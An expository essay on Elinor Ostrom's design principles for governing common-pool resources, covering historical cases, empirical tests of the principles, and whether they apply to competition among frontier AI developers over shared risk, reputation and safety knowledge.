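# Ostrom's design principles for commons, applied to frontier AI and shared compute

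## Common-pool resources and Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom's design principles are eight features that the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) found in communities that had shared a pasture, forest or irrigation system for generations without ruining it. She listed them in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compares field studies from Switzerland, Japan, Spain, the Philippines and elsewhere. In 2009 she received a Nobel Prize in economics for showing that local users can manage shared property without a central regulator or private owners. People who work on AI governance have since used the list to ask whether rival AI companies, or researchers who share a computer, could hold one another to common rules as Swiss cattle owners do. The book is largely a reply to a biologist's argument, which helps explain the principles.

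### Hardin's pasture

Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) is mainly about population growth, but people remember it for its example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal to the pasture keeps everything it earns but bears only a fraction of the damage from its overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share that damage.

Suppose ten herders share the grass. An extra cow is worth 100 to its owner but does 150 of damage, which all ten bear equally. The owner gets 100 and bears 15 of the damage, a net gain of 85. The other nine lose 15 each, or 135 in total, so the group as a whole is 50 worse off. Every herder has the same incentive, and if all ten add a cow, each gets 100, bears 15 of damage from each of the ten cows, and ends up 50 worse off than if nobody had added one. Even then, no herder has a reason to remove a cow alone, because that would give up 100 to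 save 15.

Ostrom restated the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If two herders each graze half the animals the meadow can support, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1.

Hardin saw two solutions, private ownership and government coercion. Ostrom modelled the second by adding an outside agency that fines overgrazers 2. If the agency makes no mistakes, the fine works, because overgrazing then brings 9 and restraint brings 10. But agencies make mistakes. With these payoffs, if an agency fines 75 per cent of overgrazers and wrongly fines 25 per cent of restrained herders, both choices are worth the same. If it is any less accurate, herders still do better by overgrazing. Ostrom also noted that the people who recommended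 such agencies rarely counted the cost of running them.

Hardin's larger mistake was about what a commons is. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, argue that he confused a resource with the way people govern it, and open access with a commons. Under open access anyone may take as much of the resource as they like, whereas in a governed commons a known group shares it on terms the group has set. Hardin's herdsmen never meet, agree on a number of cattle or turn a stranger away, so his story describes open access, and we can learn little from it about villages with rules.

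Ostrom still thought the model predicts well when people act separately, have little trust in one another, care mostly about the near future and cannot make binding agreements. Her examples were the collapse of the Pacific sardine fishery and of Antarctic blue whaling.

### Four kinds of good

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (subtractability) and by how hard it is to keep people out.

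| | Easy to keep people out | Hard to keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: a fishing ground |
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: subscription television | Public good: a weather forecast |

A common-pool resource, in Ostrom's definition, is a natural or man-made system large enough that excluding users is costly, though not impossible. Her examples include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers as well as fisheries and canals. Ostrom separated the system from the units that people take out of it, such as tons of fish from a fishing ground or processing time on a shared computer. The distinction matters because a renewable system lasts only if people take units no faster, on average, than it replaces them.

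None of this determines who owns the resource or what rules apply. A fishing ground can be open-access in one decade and well governed in the next.

Users of a common-pool resource face two kinds of problem, appropriation and provision. Appropriation is the taking of units from the resource, and the group has to decide who takes how much, when and where. Ostrom called anyone who takes units an appropriator, whether herder, fisher or irrigator. Provision is the work or money that creates and maintains the system, such as clearing silt from a canal. A cleared canal serves every farmer along it, including those who didn't help, so provision tempts people to free-ride, as public goods do. Trouble with one tends to spread to the other, so farmers who think the water is shared unfairly have little reason to help clear the canal.

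### The eight principles

Ostrom chose long-lived cases to work from, the youngest more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Their day-to-day rules had almost nothing in common. One village assigned rights to households, another to individual men, and in eastern Spain the right to water came with the land. So Ostrom looked one level up, for features that the whole set of rules shared. In plain words they are:

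1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Without such boundaries, outsiders can carry off whatever the members' restraint has saved.
2. The rules on taking suit local conditions and match the labour, materials or money that users put in. A rule that ignores the terrain wastes the resource, and users who see no fair return stop contributing.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. Conditions shift, and the users are the ones who know where a rule has stopped working.
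4. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them. This deals with the fear of being the only one who obeys.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence, which Ostrom called graduated sanctions. A crushing fine on a normally honest neighbour in a desperate year breeds resentment, while a repeat offender needs something stronger than a reminder.
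6. Users have quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes. Even a simple rule is open to argument: if each farmer owes a day's work on the canal, does sending a ten-year-old count?
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Where they do, anyone who dislikes a rule can go over the community's head.
8. In larger systems, governing bodies form layers, each handling what its scale suits. These are nested institutions ("nested enterprises" in the book). Farmers on a side channel have different problems from the people who look after the dam that feeds every channel, and rules at one level alone leave gaps.

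Ostrom's explanation for why this works is largely that users make a conditional promise to keep the rules, barring a dire emergency, as long as most others do. To act on that promise, they need to know what the others are doing, which is why monitoring is so important. Economists had expected nobody to volunteer for it, since the monitor does the work and everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom answered that monitors also benefit individually, because they learn whether it still makes sense to comply. A small fine has a similar effect, because the offender learns that cheats get caught and that other people are therefore probably not cheating either.

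Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and declined to say that a lasting commons must have all eight features. Later researchers have tested the list on many more cases. The book deliberately covered only renewable resources within a single country, each used by 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on it. The users could badly hurt one another, but Ostrom left out cases where they could do major harm to outsiders or form a cartel and move the market price.

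### Two commons that lasted and one that failed

Ostrom drew on the anthropologist Robert Netting's study of Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Farmers there own their gardens, grainfields and hay meadows privately and hold the high summer pastures, known as the alp, in common. In 1483 the residents signed articles founding an association to regulate the alp, the forests and the waste land. An outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to any of these unless the existing members agreed.

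A rule written down in 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the alp than they could feed through the winter. This tied each citizen's summer herd to his limited supply of winter feed, so nobody could buy a herd in spring, fatten it on the common grass and sell it in autumn. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the quota and kept half of the fine. Checking took little extra work because the shared herdsmen already had to count the cows as soon as they arrived, since each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. The cattle owners met every year to discuss rules and elect officials. They also had to work on paths, huts and avalanche damage, usually in proportion to the number of animals they owned.

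Ostrom finds the first seven principles in Törbel and treats the eighth as not relevant to a commons of its size. Late marriage, long gaps between births and steady emigration helped the rules work by limiting the number of people who wanted grass. The villagers were also familiar with private ownership, having had private plots for at least five centuries. Netting argued that they kept land in common where dividing it into small plots made little sense because it was low-yielding, unreliable and useful only in large stretches.

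Water is easier to steal than grass, and it has always been scarce around Valencia, on Spain's dry eastern coast. Eighty-four irrigators from two local canals met in a monastery in May 1435 to approve formal rules on water shares, upkeep, officials and fines. Some of the customs they wrote down were already centuries old. The canals draw on the Turia River and serve about 16,000 hectares, most of it in farms smaller than one hectare.

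When water is low, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order, starting at the head of the channel. Each farmer in turn may take as much as the crops need, provided none is wasted. A farmer who is not ready at the gate must wait for the next round. This system puts the two people with the most to gain from cheating side by side, because one would like to run over time while the next is waiting to start. In a severe drought, the crops in most need get water first instead.

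The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal and who appoints guards to patrol it. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside the cathedral. They hear complaints in public, without lawyers, and rule on the spot. The syndic of the canal in dispute does not take part in the ruling. The same officers can then meet as a committee to handle matters that affect all seven canals, such as when to bring in the low-water rules. This makes Valencia an example of the eighth principle as well as the sixth.

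The best evidence on how well people obeyed the rules comes from nearby Castellón, which had a very similar system. Its books of fines survive for two years and record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The law allowed heavy fines, but officials charged a few pennies at most, varying the amount with the offence and probably with the offender's means. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year were fined only once that year.

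Ostrom used these records to estimate the rate of cheating. Castellón had roughly 1,000 households, and if the water came round every two weeks, each had about 25 chances a year to steal some. About 200 recorded thefts out of those 25,000 chances is a rate below 1 per cent. The two-week interval is an assumption, and the guards must have missed some thieves, but even four times as many thefts would put the rate at about 3 per cent.

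Mawelle, a fishing village on the southern tip of Sri Lanka, shows how good rules can fail. Its fishers worked from the beach with nets half a mile long, and there was room for only two nets at a time. They rotated the nets in a set order between the two launching sites so that every owner got a fair chance at the best spot at dawn, when catches and prices were highest. Although the village was otherwise prone to violence, the anthropologist Paul Alexander never saw a quarrel over turns in his two years there.

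The fishers could not limit the number of nets. The beach could keep 20 or 30 in profitable use. A 1933 law was supposed to freeze the number at the 32 then registered, but officials did not enforce it. As fish prices rose, the number reached 71 by 1945. In 1946 an official accepted a petition for a cap of 77, which slowed the growth for a while. In the mid-1960s, two local faction leaders used their links with politicians to register 24 more nets. The other fishers tried to shut the newcomers out by restarting the sequence before it reached the new nets. This ended in a brawl at sea in 1966, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971 the village had about 100 nets, and the average net was used seven times that year.

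The fishers knew what extra nets would do to their incomes, had rules that suited the beach, and watched one another closely. Ostrom's summary table also lists graduated sanctions, though her text does not. The fishers lacked a closed boundary, a forum for changing the rules, a way to settle the dispute over new nets, and any layer of government that would back their decisions. Most importantly, they had no recognised right to decide, so a man with a friend in parliament could override what most of the village wanted.

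### Why people compare AI to a pasture

Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability, is now built by a handful of companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with several Chinese developers trailing them. Each can reason much as Hardin's herdsman did: holding back hurts the company badly and protects nobody if its rivals carry on. The journalist Sigal Samuel made an early popular version of this comparison in a July 2023 Vox article, *AI is a “tragedy of the commons.” We’ve got solutions for that*, and proposed Ostrom's principles as the remedy. For Samuel, the overused resource is society's capacity to absorb the effects of AI without disaster. This is closer to Hardin's example of a river into which every factory empties its waste than to his pasture.

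## How well the evidence supports the principles

Ostrom arrived at her list after failing to find specific rules that went with the survival of a commons. In the 1980s, she and colleagues at Indiana University coded many case studies by historians, anthropologists, engineers and others, and she searched them for such rules. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalled spending weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics, and feeling like "a dope" because she found no pattern. She then asked what the long-lived systems shared at a more general level. She did not think the farmers and fishers had these principles consciously in mind, just as many artists paint well without having studied the principles they use.

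Ostrom also needed to compare lasting commons with failed ones, because a feature found in both can't explain why some last. Her 1990 comparison covers 14 cases, of which she judged six robust, three fragile and five failures. The robust cases met every principle that applied to them, and no failure met more than three.

Ostrom's cases are weaker evidence for the principles than they seem. She had drawn the principles from five of the robust cases, so those five were bound to fit, as she acknowledged. The fragile cases are also weak evidence, since she called them fragile partly because they lacked some of the principles. For example, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey was coping well at the time, and she doubted its future mainly because nothing limited the number of fishers. That leaves five failures and one success, a group of groundwater basins in California. The same basins, as they were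 before their users reformed them, are also one of the five failures.

### What later studies found

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the principles against 91 studies written after Ostrom's book. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive) and used the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33, while every type of empirical study averaged 3.5 or more, so the harshest critics were mostly arguing from theory.

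They then took 77 cases from the more detailed studies. A case counted as a success if its author reported good long-term management of the resource, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. For each principle, the coders recorded whether it was present or absent, or left it blank if the author had not said enough to tell. They split three of the principles in two, which made 11 features. The last column below is the number of cases that fit the theory (successes with the feature and failures without it) divided by the number that don't.

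| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Fitting cases per misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Someone monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
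| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| Users help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
| Right to organise recognised | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
| Nested institutions | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

For every feature, the cases that fit the theory outnumbered those that didn't by at least two to one. Nesting had the least support and was the only feature whose link with success was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Missing data matters too, because only 22 of the 77 cases had enough information to assess proportionality, which is second in the table.

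Principles 1, 2 and 4 were split because each combined two conditions that can occur separately. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, may know which group has first claim to a pasture even though grazing areas overlap and neighbours negotiate access as they need it. Critics had complained that Ostrom's boundaries were too rigid for such places. The table partly supports them, since clear membership has much better support than clear boundaries around the resource.

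Principle 2 originally required both that rules suit local conditions and that each user get a fair return for what they put in. The town of Dhulikhel in Nepal failed the first requirement when it banned villagers from taking anything from a forest, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs they had always gathered, and compliance was poor.

For principle 4, the coders separated having monitors at all from having monitors who are accountable to the users. Cox and colleagues' revised list instead separates monitoring the users from monitoring the condition of the resource. They had found both kinds of monitoring important in the studies, but the counts above do not test the revised distinction.

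### Which combinations go with success

Examining the features one at a time cannot show whether they depend on one another. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) had teams of three recode 69 of the same cases, covering forests, irrigation systems and fisheries. They also used a stricter standard for success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. By that standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed.

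Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the 11 features, and failed cases had 4.3. According to the paper's text, cases with ten or eleven features always succeeded, but its breakdown gives success rates in that group of 86 per cent for irrigation and 83 per cent for forestry. Only fisheries reached 100 per cent. With either set of figures, having more of the features is strongly associated with success.

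The team used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations of principles mattered. This method records each case as a row of yeses and noes, then uses Boolean algebra to find the simplest combinations that account for the successes. A condition is necessary if success never occurs without it, and sufficient if it can produce success by itself. The method needs complete information, which only 27 of the 69 cases had.

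Among those 27, most successful combinations included a clearly bounded resource, benefits in proportion to contributions, accountable monitors and a way to settle disputes. These were not enough without one of four sets of five or six further features. All four sets included clear membership, but one did not depend on graduated sanctions and another did not depend on nesting.

The evidence for these combinations is shaky. Eleven features can combine in 2,048 ways, and 27 cases can show only a few of them. The team reran the analysis twice, treating every unknown feature first as absent and then as present, and the results made them wary of naming any one combination as the general answer. They were more confident that having more than eight features greatly improves the odds of success, whatever the resource. Failure was associated with the absence of local fit, proportionality, accountable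 monitors and graduated sanctions. No single principle was both necessary and sufficient for success.

The two reviews therefore agree about accountable monitors and proportionality but disagree about graduated sanctions. These are near the bottom of the earlier table, but Baggio and colleagues rank them just behind the two halves of principle 2. Baggio and colleagues also found that clear membership seemed to matter more in fisheries, where the catch moves and the sea is hard to watch, while accountable monitors seemed to matter more in forests and irrigation. I would not rely on the fishery result, since 13 of the 20 fisheries had no information about whether monitors were accountable to anyone.

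### Whether the principles cause the success

Ostrom selected her long-lived cases for their survival. Communities that tried the same arrangements and collapsed within a decade have left fewer records, and if many of them had clear boundaries and elected guards, the principles look better than they are. She included failures to address this, and both reviews did the same on a larger scale. This solves only part of the problem, because the mix of cases still depends on what researchers chose to write up. The political scientist Arun Agrawal noted in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability* (2002) that researchers tend to pick successes for single case studies. So "27 of 28" can't be read as the chance that a new institution with accountable monitors will survive. Following institutions from their first year would give a better estimate. Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An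 Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*, listed the performance of young institutions among the gaps in earlier reviews.

Some of the correlation between the principles and success also comes from how success was defined. Ostrom called an institution robust if it had lasted and its working rules had changed over time under agreed higher-level rules, which is close to principle 3 (rule-making by users). Baggio's team counted a case as a success only if it was free of serious conflict, which favours places with a good way of settling disputes. Cox's team relied mainly on how well the community had managed the resource, and on that measure rule-making by users and dispute settlement have only moderate support.

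The evidence also depends on the coders' judgement. Researchers seldom write case studies to answer a coder's questions, and a feature may exist only on paper. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, had graduated penalties in their rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Cox and colleagues guarded against their own bias by following each author's interpretation over theirs, though they did not have a second person code every case. The 31 studies that never mention Ostrom's principles were, if anything, slightly more favourable to them than the 60 that do, which suggests that the support does not come from researchers who knew her work and went looking for the principles. Baggio's team still found enough disagreement with the earlier coding to call for common guidelines. Neither group was entirely independent of Ostrom. The 2010 reviewers worked at her university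 and thanked her for comments on the draft, and two of the 2016 authors had written papers with her.

Even perfect coding of the cases would not show whether the principles cause success or result from it. A thriving commons can pay for guards and meetings, so success may produce some of the principles. Communities can also adopt them in response to trouble. One statistical study of village forests in the Indian Himalaya found that forests were in better condition where villagers had hired a guard for more months of the year. In a later study of 95 forests, Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found the reverse and concluded that villagers were hiring guards because their forests were in poor shape.

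Comparing similar commons helps somewhat. The Dhulikhel and Jyalachitti forests are in the same ecological zone and have users of similar means. In 1992, officials handed the Jyalachitti forest over to a users' group, which wrote its own rules and paid its own guards. That forest grew back while Dhulikhel's got worse. But the two places differed on several principles at once, and party politics also split Dhulikhel's users.

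At Gal Oya, an irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka, outside organisers helped farmers form groups of about 12 to 15 along each field channel. On one channel, where no water had reached the far end for about twenty years, 15 Tamil and 12 Sinhalese farmers cleared the blockage together in three days. About 80 per cent of farmers said channel clearing had been poor before the groups existed, and 6 per cent said it was poor in 1986. The improvement came after the groups formed, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect from that of other changes the project brought. Laboratory experiments give firmer evidence on narrower points. For example, they find that people who overharvest when acting anonymously stop when they can talk face to face.

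The hardest objection to answer is that the list leaves out other conditions that may matter. Agrawal counted ten conditions in Ostrom's eight principles, 14 in Robert Wade's study of irrigation in south Indian villages, and perhaps 35 across the literature. With so many candidates and so few cases, researchers cannot tell which conditions affect outcomes, and the same rule may have different effects in different settings. Agrawal's earlier article, *Common Property Institutions and Sustainable Governance of Resources* (2001), called compiling such lists "a flawed and impossibly costly research task".

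The lasting communities Ostrom studied had stable populations without great differences in wealth, skill or ethnicity, and their members expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. Perhaps people like that find it easy both to adopt the principles and to look after a pasture. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor similarly argued that the fundamental condition was a community whose members were all vulnerable to one another. Outside markets can matter too. In 48 irrigation communities in south India, farmers generally cooperated less where they had closer links to towns and markets.

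In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom replied that factors such as group size, leadership and markets help determine whether people organise, whereas the principles are meant to explain why some of the resulting institutions last. The distinction is fair, but it does not cover markets, which can also undo arrangements that worked for generations. Cox's team accepted that the list is incomplete and argued that this does not cancel the association they had found. That is true, but they had found only an association. More recent work has added conditions, including resistance from the people involved, the subject of *Actor Resistance Influences Effectiveness of Ostrom's Design Principles for Governing Contested Landscapes* (2024).

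### What a borrower may claim

Ostrom thought it unlikely that any list of principles could be both necessary and sufficient for a lasting commons. She claimed that a group that meets most of her principles is more likely to survive shocks, and that one that meets none will probably fail fairly soon. The evidence reasonably supports this claim for communities like the ones she studied, with the most consistent support for accountable monitoring and a fair return on contributions. It does not justify adopting one principle, such as monitoring, and expecting it to work without the others.

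Ostrom suggested that project planners turn the list into starting questions rather than treat it as a blueprint. Who is monitoring, and do they have a good reason to do it well? Can the sanctions be adjusted so that someone who makes a small mistake gets a warning? The answers have to come from the place and the people concerned, just as principle 2 says rules should fit local conditions.

Cox and colleagues studied only communities managing natural resources, which are very different from rival AI companies. They thought it plausible that proportionality, dispute settlement, participation and nesting would also help at larger scales, but they had no data on this. Anyone who cites Ostrom in favour of a pact between AI companies therefore has to show separately that what the companies share, and how they depend on one another, is similar enough to a fishery or a canal for the comparison to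 hold.

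## What is shared in frontier AI, and how it differs from a fishery

The usual case for applying Ostrom's principles to AI companies has two premises. The first is that AI developers face a commons dilemma, in which each gains by pressing ahead but all would do better if everyone held back. The second is that Ostrom's principles work because they solve that dilemma. If both are true, the principles should help AI developers too.

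The first premise fails if the companies share no resource that one of them can use up at the others' expense, or if they would all rather race. The second premise is doubtful because Ostrom's villages had other advantages that AI companies may lack.

### Four things the companies might share

Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, is a private good for the big developers, who compete for it as they compete for engineers. Like a common-pool resource, it is scarce, and one user's share is unavailable to others. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts the resources behind AI into data, compute, models, knowledge and energy, and singles out compute as especially rival, since a chip that is busy with one company's training run can't do another's. But compute is also easy to detect, measure and withhold, and a very concentrated industry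 makes the chips. Ostrom could call a mainframe a common-pool resource because a group of people already shared the machine. Researchers on a public cluster share one in the same way, but OpenAI and Google do not when they train a model.

Garrido-Merchán still treats all five resources as commons because each needs upkeep or can get congested. Almost anything would pass that test, including a car factory. The paper's definition of a commons-governed institution is stricter and more useful. It requires a defined community to set its own terms of access, which rules out a company's private data centre.

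Samuel's candidate was society's capacity to absorb the effects of AI. If a society can cope with only so much danger, a company that builds a hazardous model uses up some of that capacity, and it is hard to stop a well-funded newcomer from doing the same. The capacity therefore meets both tests for a common-pool resource. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, treats the risks of new technologies as commons of this kind. They can be called risk commons, meaning shared exposures to harm that many actors can each increase. The main difficulty is measurement. The herdsmen of Törbel could count cows, but nobody has a comparable unit for the danger that one more model adds.

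The companies also share a public reputation, which the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called a "reputation commons". When outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones, one firm's accident makes people trust all of them less, and no firm can keep a careless rival out of the industry. The companies themselves bear most of this damage, so they have a selfish reason to police one another. But hiding an accident protects the industry's reputation just as well as preventing one. Stern cites related work by Prakash and Potoski on how single corporations will follow costly environmental practices to protect their standing with customers and competitors. That kind of reputation is private, and a company benefits from it when the public can tell that company apart from the rest.

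Safety knowledge, such as a method for detecting deception in a model, works as well for the tenth company that uses it as for the first, and is nearly impossible to keep from others once published. But *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) points out that the chips, money and specialists needed to produce this knowledge are rival and excludable. Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep them secret.

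| Candidate | Does one company's use leave less for others? | Is it hard to keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | No | Private good, unless a group already shares the machine |
| Risk that society will bear | Yes, though nobody can measure it well | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| The industry's reputation | Yes | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| Safety knowledge | No | Yes, once published | Public good; closer to a club good while secret |

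Only risk and reputation fit. Risk matters more because it is why most people want the companies to restrain themselves.

### Whether the companies would rather race

A shared risk creates a dilemma for the companies only if they would all be better off with less of it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when this is true for two companies that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop its technology, from a full stop to top speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or public institutions, rises at a steady rate below top speed. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster may strike, and the chance of one stays the same or rises as the company gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks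 with its rival's.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither company can improve on by changing only its own. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but "pacing" is. In pacing, companies that are level with each other advance no faster than the safety threshold. In between, both can be equilibria, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

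A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, with α the larger. When both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. When both pace themselves to the safety threshold, which rises at a fraction g of top speed, the rate is g(α − β). Pacing therefore reduces profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β), and it leaves the companies jointly better off only if racing carries a hazard at least that large. For example, if racing makes both companies' profits grow by 20 per cent a year and safety advances at half of top speed, pacing reduces growth by 10 percentage points, so the two companies do better by racing whenever the hazard is below about 10 per cent a year.

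Below that level the companies are not in a commons dilemma with each other, because they all want the same thing and everyone else loses by it. Even an association of developers with perfect monitoring would have nothing to enforce, because no member would want the others to slow down. This result depends on counting only lost profits as the companies' share of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider losses would hold back more readily.

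Public statements are some evidence that the leading companies see more danger than this, or care about more than profit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits. Their concern is a version of the cartel problem, which Ostrom excluded from her cases.

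Other writers disagree about whether racing is rational even when the danger is great. Much of this work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Under standard investment theory, a company should wait when a mistake would be costly and impossible to undo. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this advice fails for AGI because the catastrophe would hit every company, whoever caused it. The danger therefore does not affect the choice between moving first and waiting, which leaves only the fear of being beaten. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases several risks, brings smaller benefits than advocates expect, and makes opponents more likely to race too.

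The disagreement is largely about whether one side's restraint changes what the other side does. If it doesn't, a company that pauses loses its position without reducing the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can last because each company sees the other's progress and can respond. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts.

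*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development partly according to what their opponent had just done. That resembles the conditional promise Ostrom found in the villages she studied. But players who were behind in the race were also more inclined to choose unsafe development. This had no equivalent in Törbel, where a farmer with fewer cows than his neighbour was poorer but was not about to lose the alp to him.

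### Too much danger or too little safety

Agafonow and Pérez (2026) compare the race for AGI to shepherds overgrazing an open pasture. They call the race an additive tragedy, since developers add danger, whereas the shepherds' tragedy is subtractive because they remove grass. Hardin's polluted river is also additive. The two kinds are economically similar, since adding a ton of waste to a river has the same effect as removing some quantity of clean water.

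There is a little evidence that Ostrom's principles carry over to additive problems. In *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) looked for the eight principles in the international trade in electronic waste and in the development of Linux, a free operating system whose contributors sometimes add faulty or malicious code. They studied ten articles on waste policy, 53 email discussions of rejected Linux code, and other documents, and concluded that the principles tend to appear where people manage such burdens well. Two cases can do little more than suggest that additive problems are governable in Ostrom's way.

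The worst risks from AI may also not be additive. If ten herders each put an extra cow on the meadow, the damage adds up, and if nine of them refrain, most of the meadow survives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable company, so it doesn't change when a follower catches up or stops. Angle's *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) makes a similar point about biotechnology and geo-engineering, where one group acting alone could affect the whole world. A pact on frontier AI might therefore fail if one company cheats once, whereas Castellón's canals could tolerate a little theft.

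Agafonow and Pérez also examine whether a developer can restrain itself. They compare OpenAI's structure with the nonprofit corporation, which AI experts had suggested as more trustworthy. OpenAI's governance was supposed to keep financial backers and other equity holders from interfering in its decisions, but they find that it failed. They propose controlling access to certain microchips as tightly as uranium, so that only authorised laboratories could get them, and requiring developers to keep AGI in isolated computer environments. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for regulating applications but missing AGI itself. This criticism seems too strong, since the Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

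The finding about OpenAI counts against trusting any one company to govern itself, but it is much weaker evidence on whether several companies could govern one another. Törbel's farmers weren't unusually self-restrained either, so they monitored one another by counting cows.

Blomquist and colleagues instead ask why markets supply too little AI safety. A company that makes AI safer pays the full cost, while the benefit goes to everyone, including rivals that contributed nothing. International statements differ on what the public good is, which matters for deciding what to fund. It is safety methods and ways to verify them in a statement from a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, and scientific understanding of AI in the Manhattan Declaration of the same year.

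A single member of a group may gain enough from a public good to provide it alone, and economists call such a group "privileged." The United States or China might pay for safety research for this reason. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers could also set useful standards out of self-interest, but add that powers acting separately may drive one another to race. They also say that calling safety a global responsibility must not relieve the leading developers of their own responsibility.

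The two framings lead to different remedies. If companies are adding too much danger, somebody has to limit who may build the most dangerous systems and how fast, and check that companies comply. If there is too little safety research, somebody has to pay for more of it and spread the results. Keeping outsiders away helps with the first problem but makes the second worse. Törbel gained by keeping outsiders off the alp, whereas everyone is safer if a careless company abroad gets the best safety methods for free.

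AI has both problems, just as the farmers on a canal had to share the water and clear the silt. Solving one won't necessarily solve the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can develop, racing remains an equilibrium if the danger is low enough.

### Stern's six traits

On the second premise, *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues on evolutionary grounds that Ostrom's principles work because they weaken destructive competition inside a group and favour behaviour that benefits the whole group. If that is right, the principles protect a resource only as far as the group's own welfare depends on it, and a group of users that cooperates very well can still do great harm to its neighbours.

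Stern identified six traits that local commons share, apart from Ostrom's design principles. The right-hand columns below apply these traits to frontier AI, treated as a risk commons.

| Trait of local commons | Frontier AI | For or against |
|---|---|---|
| The resource is local or regional | Models have users everywhere, and a disaster could be worldwide | Against |
| Tens to a few thousand people use it | A handful of companies work at the frontier | For |
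| Users deliberately take the thing that runs out | Danger is a by-product of making useful models | Against |
| Those who gain from overuse also bear the damage | Most of the harm would fall on outsiders | Against |
| Users share a culture and institutions | The companies answer to rival governments, chiefly American and Chinese | Against |
| People can learn from experience | Small failures teach something, but a catastrophe may allow no second try | Mostly against |

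The small number of developers is an advantage, because the heads of the leading AI companies can meet in one room. Stern's global commons, such as the climate, have millions or billions of users, and nobody can negotiate with them all or notice when one cheats.

Some of the reasons AI seems harder to govern than a fishery are weaker than they look. Stern worries about unintended damage mainly because people overlook it, as commuters seldom think about the atmosphere when they drive to work. AI executives, however, talk publicly about the dangers of their products. Cultural difference is also a smaller problem if only American companies join a pact, but that leaves their Chinese competitors outside it, and newcomers undid the fishery at Mawelle.

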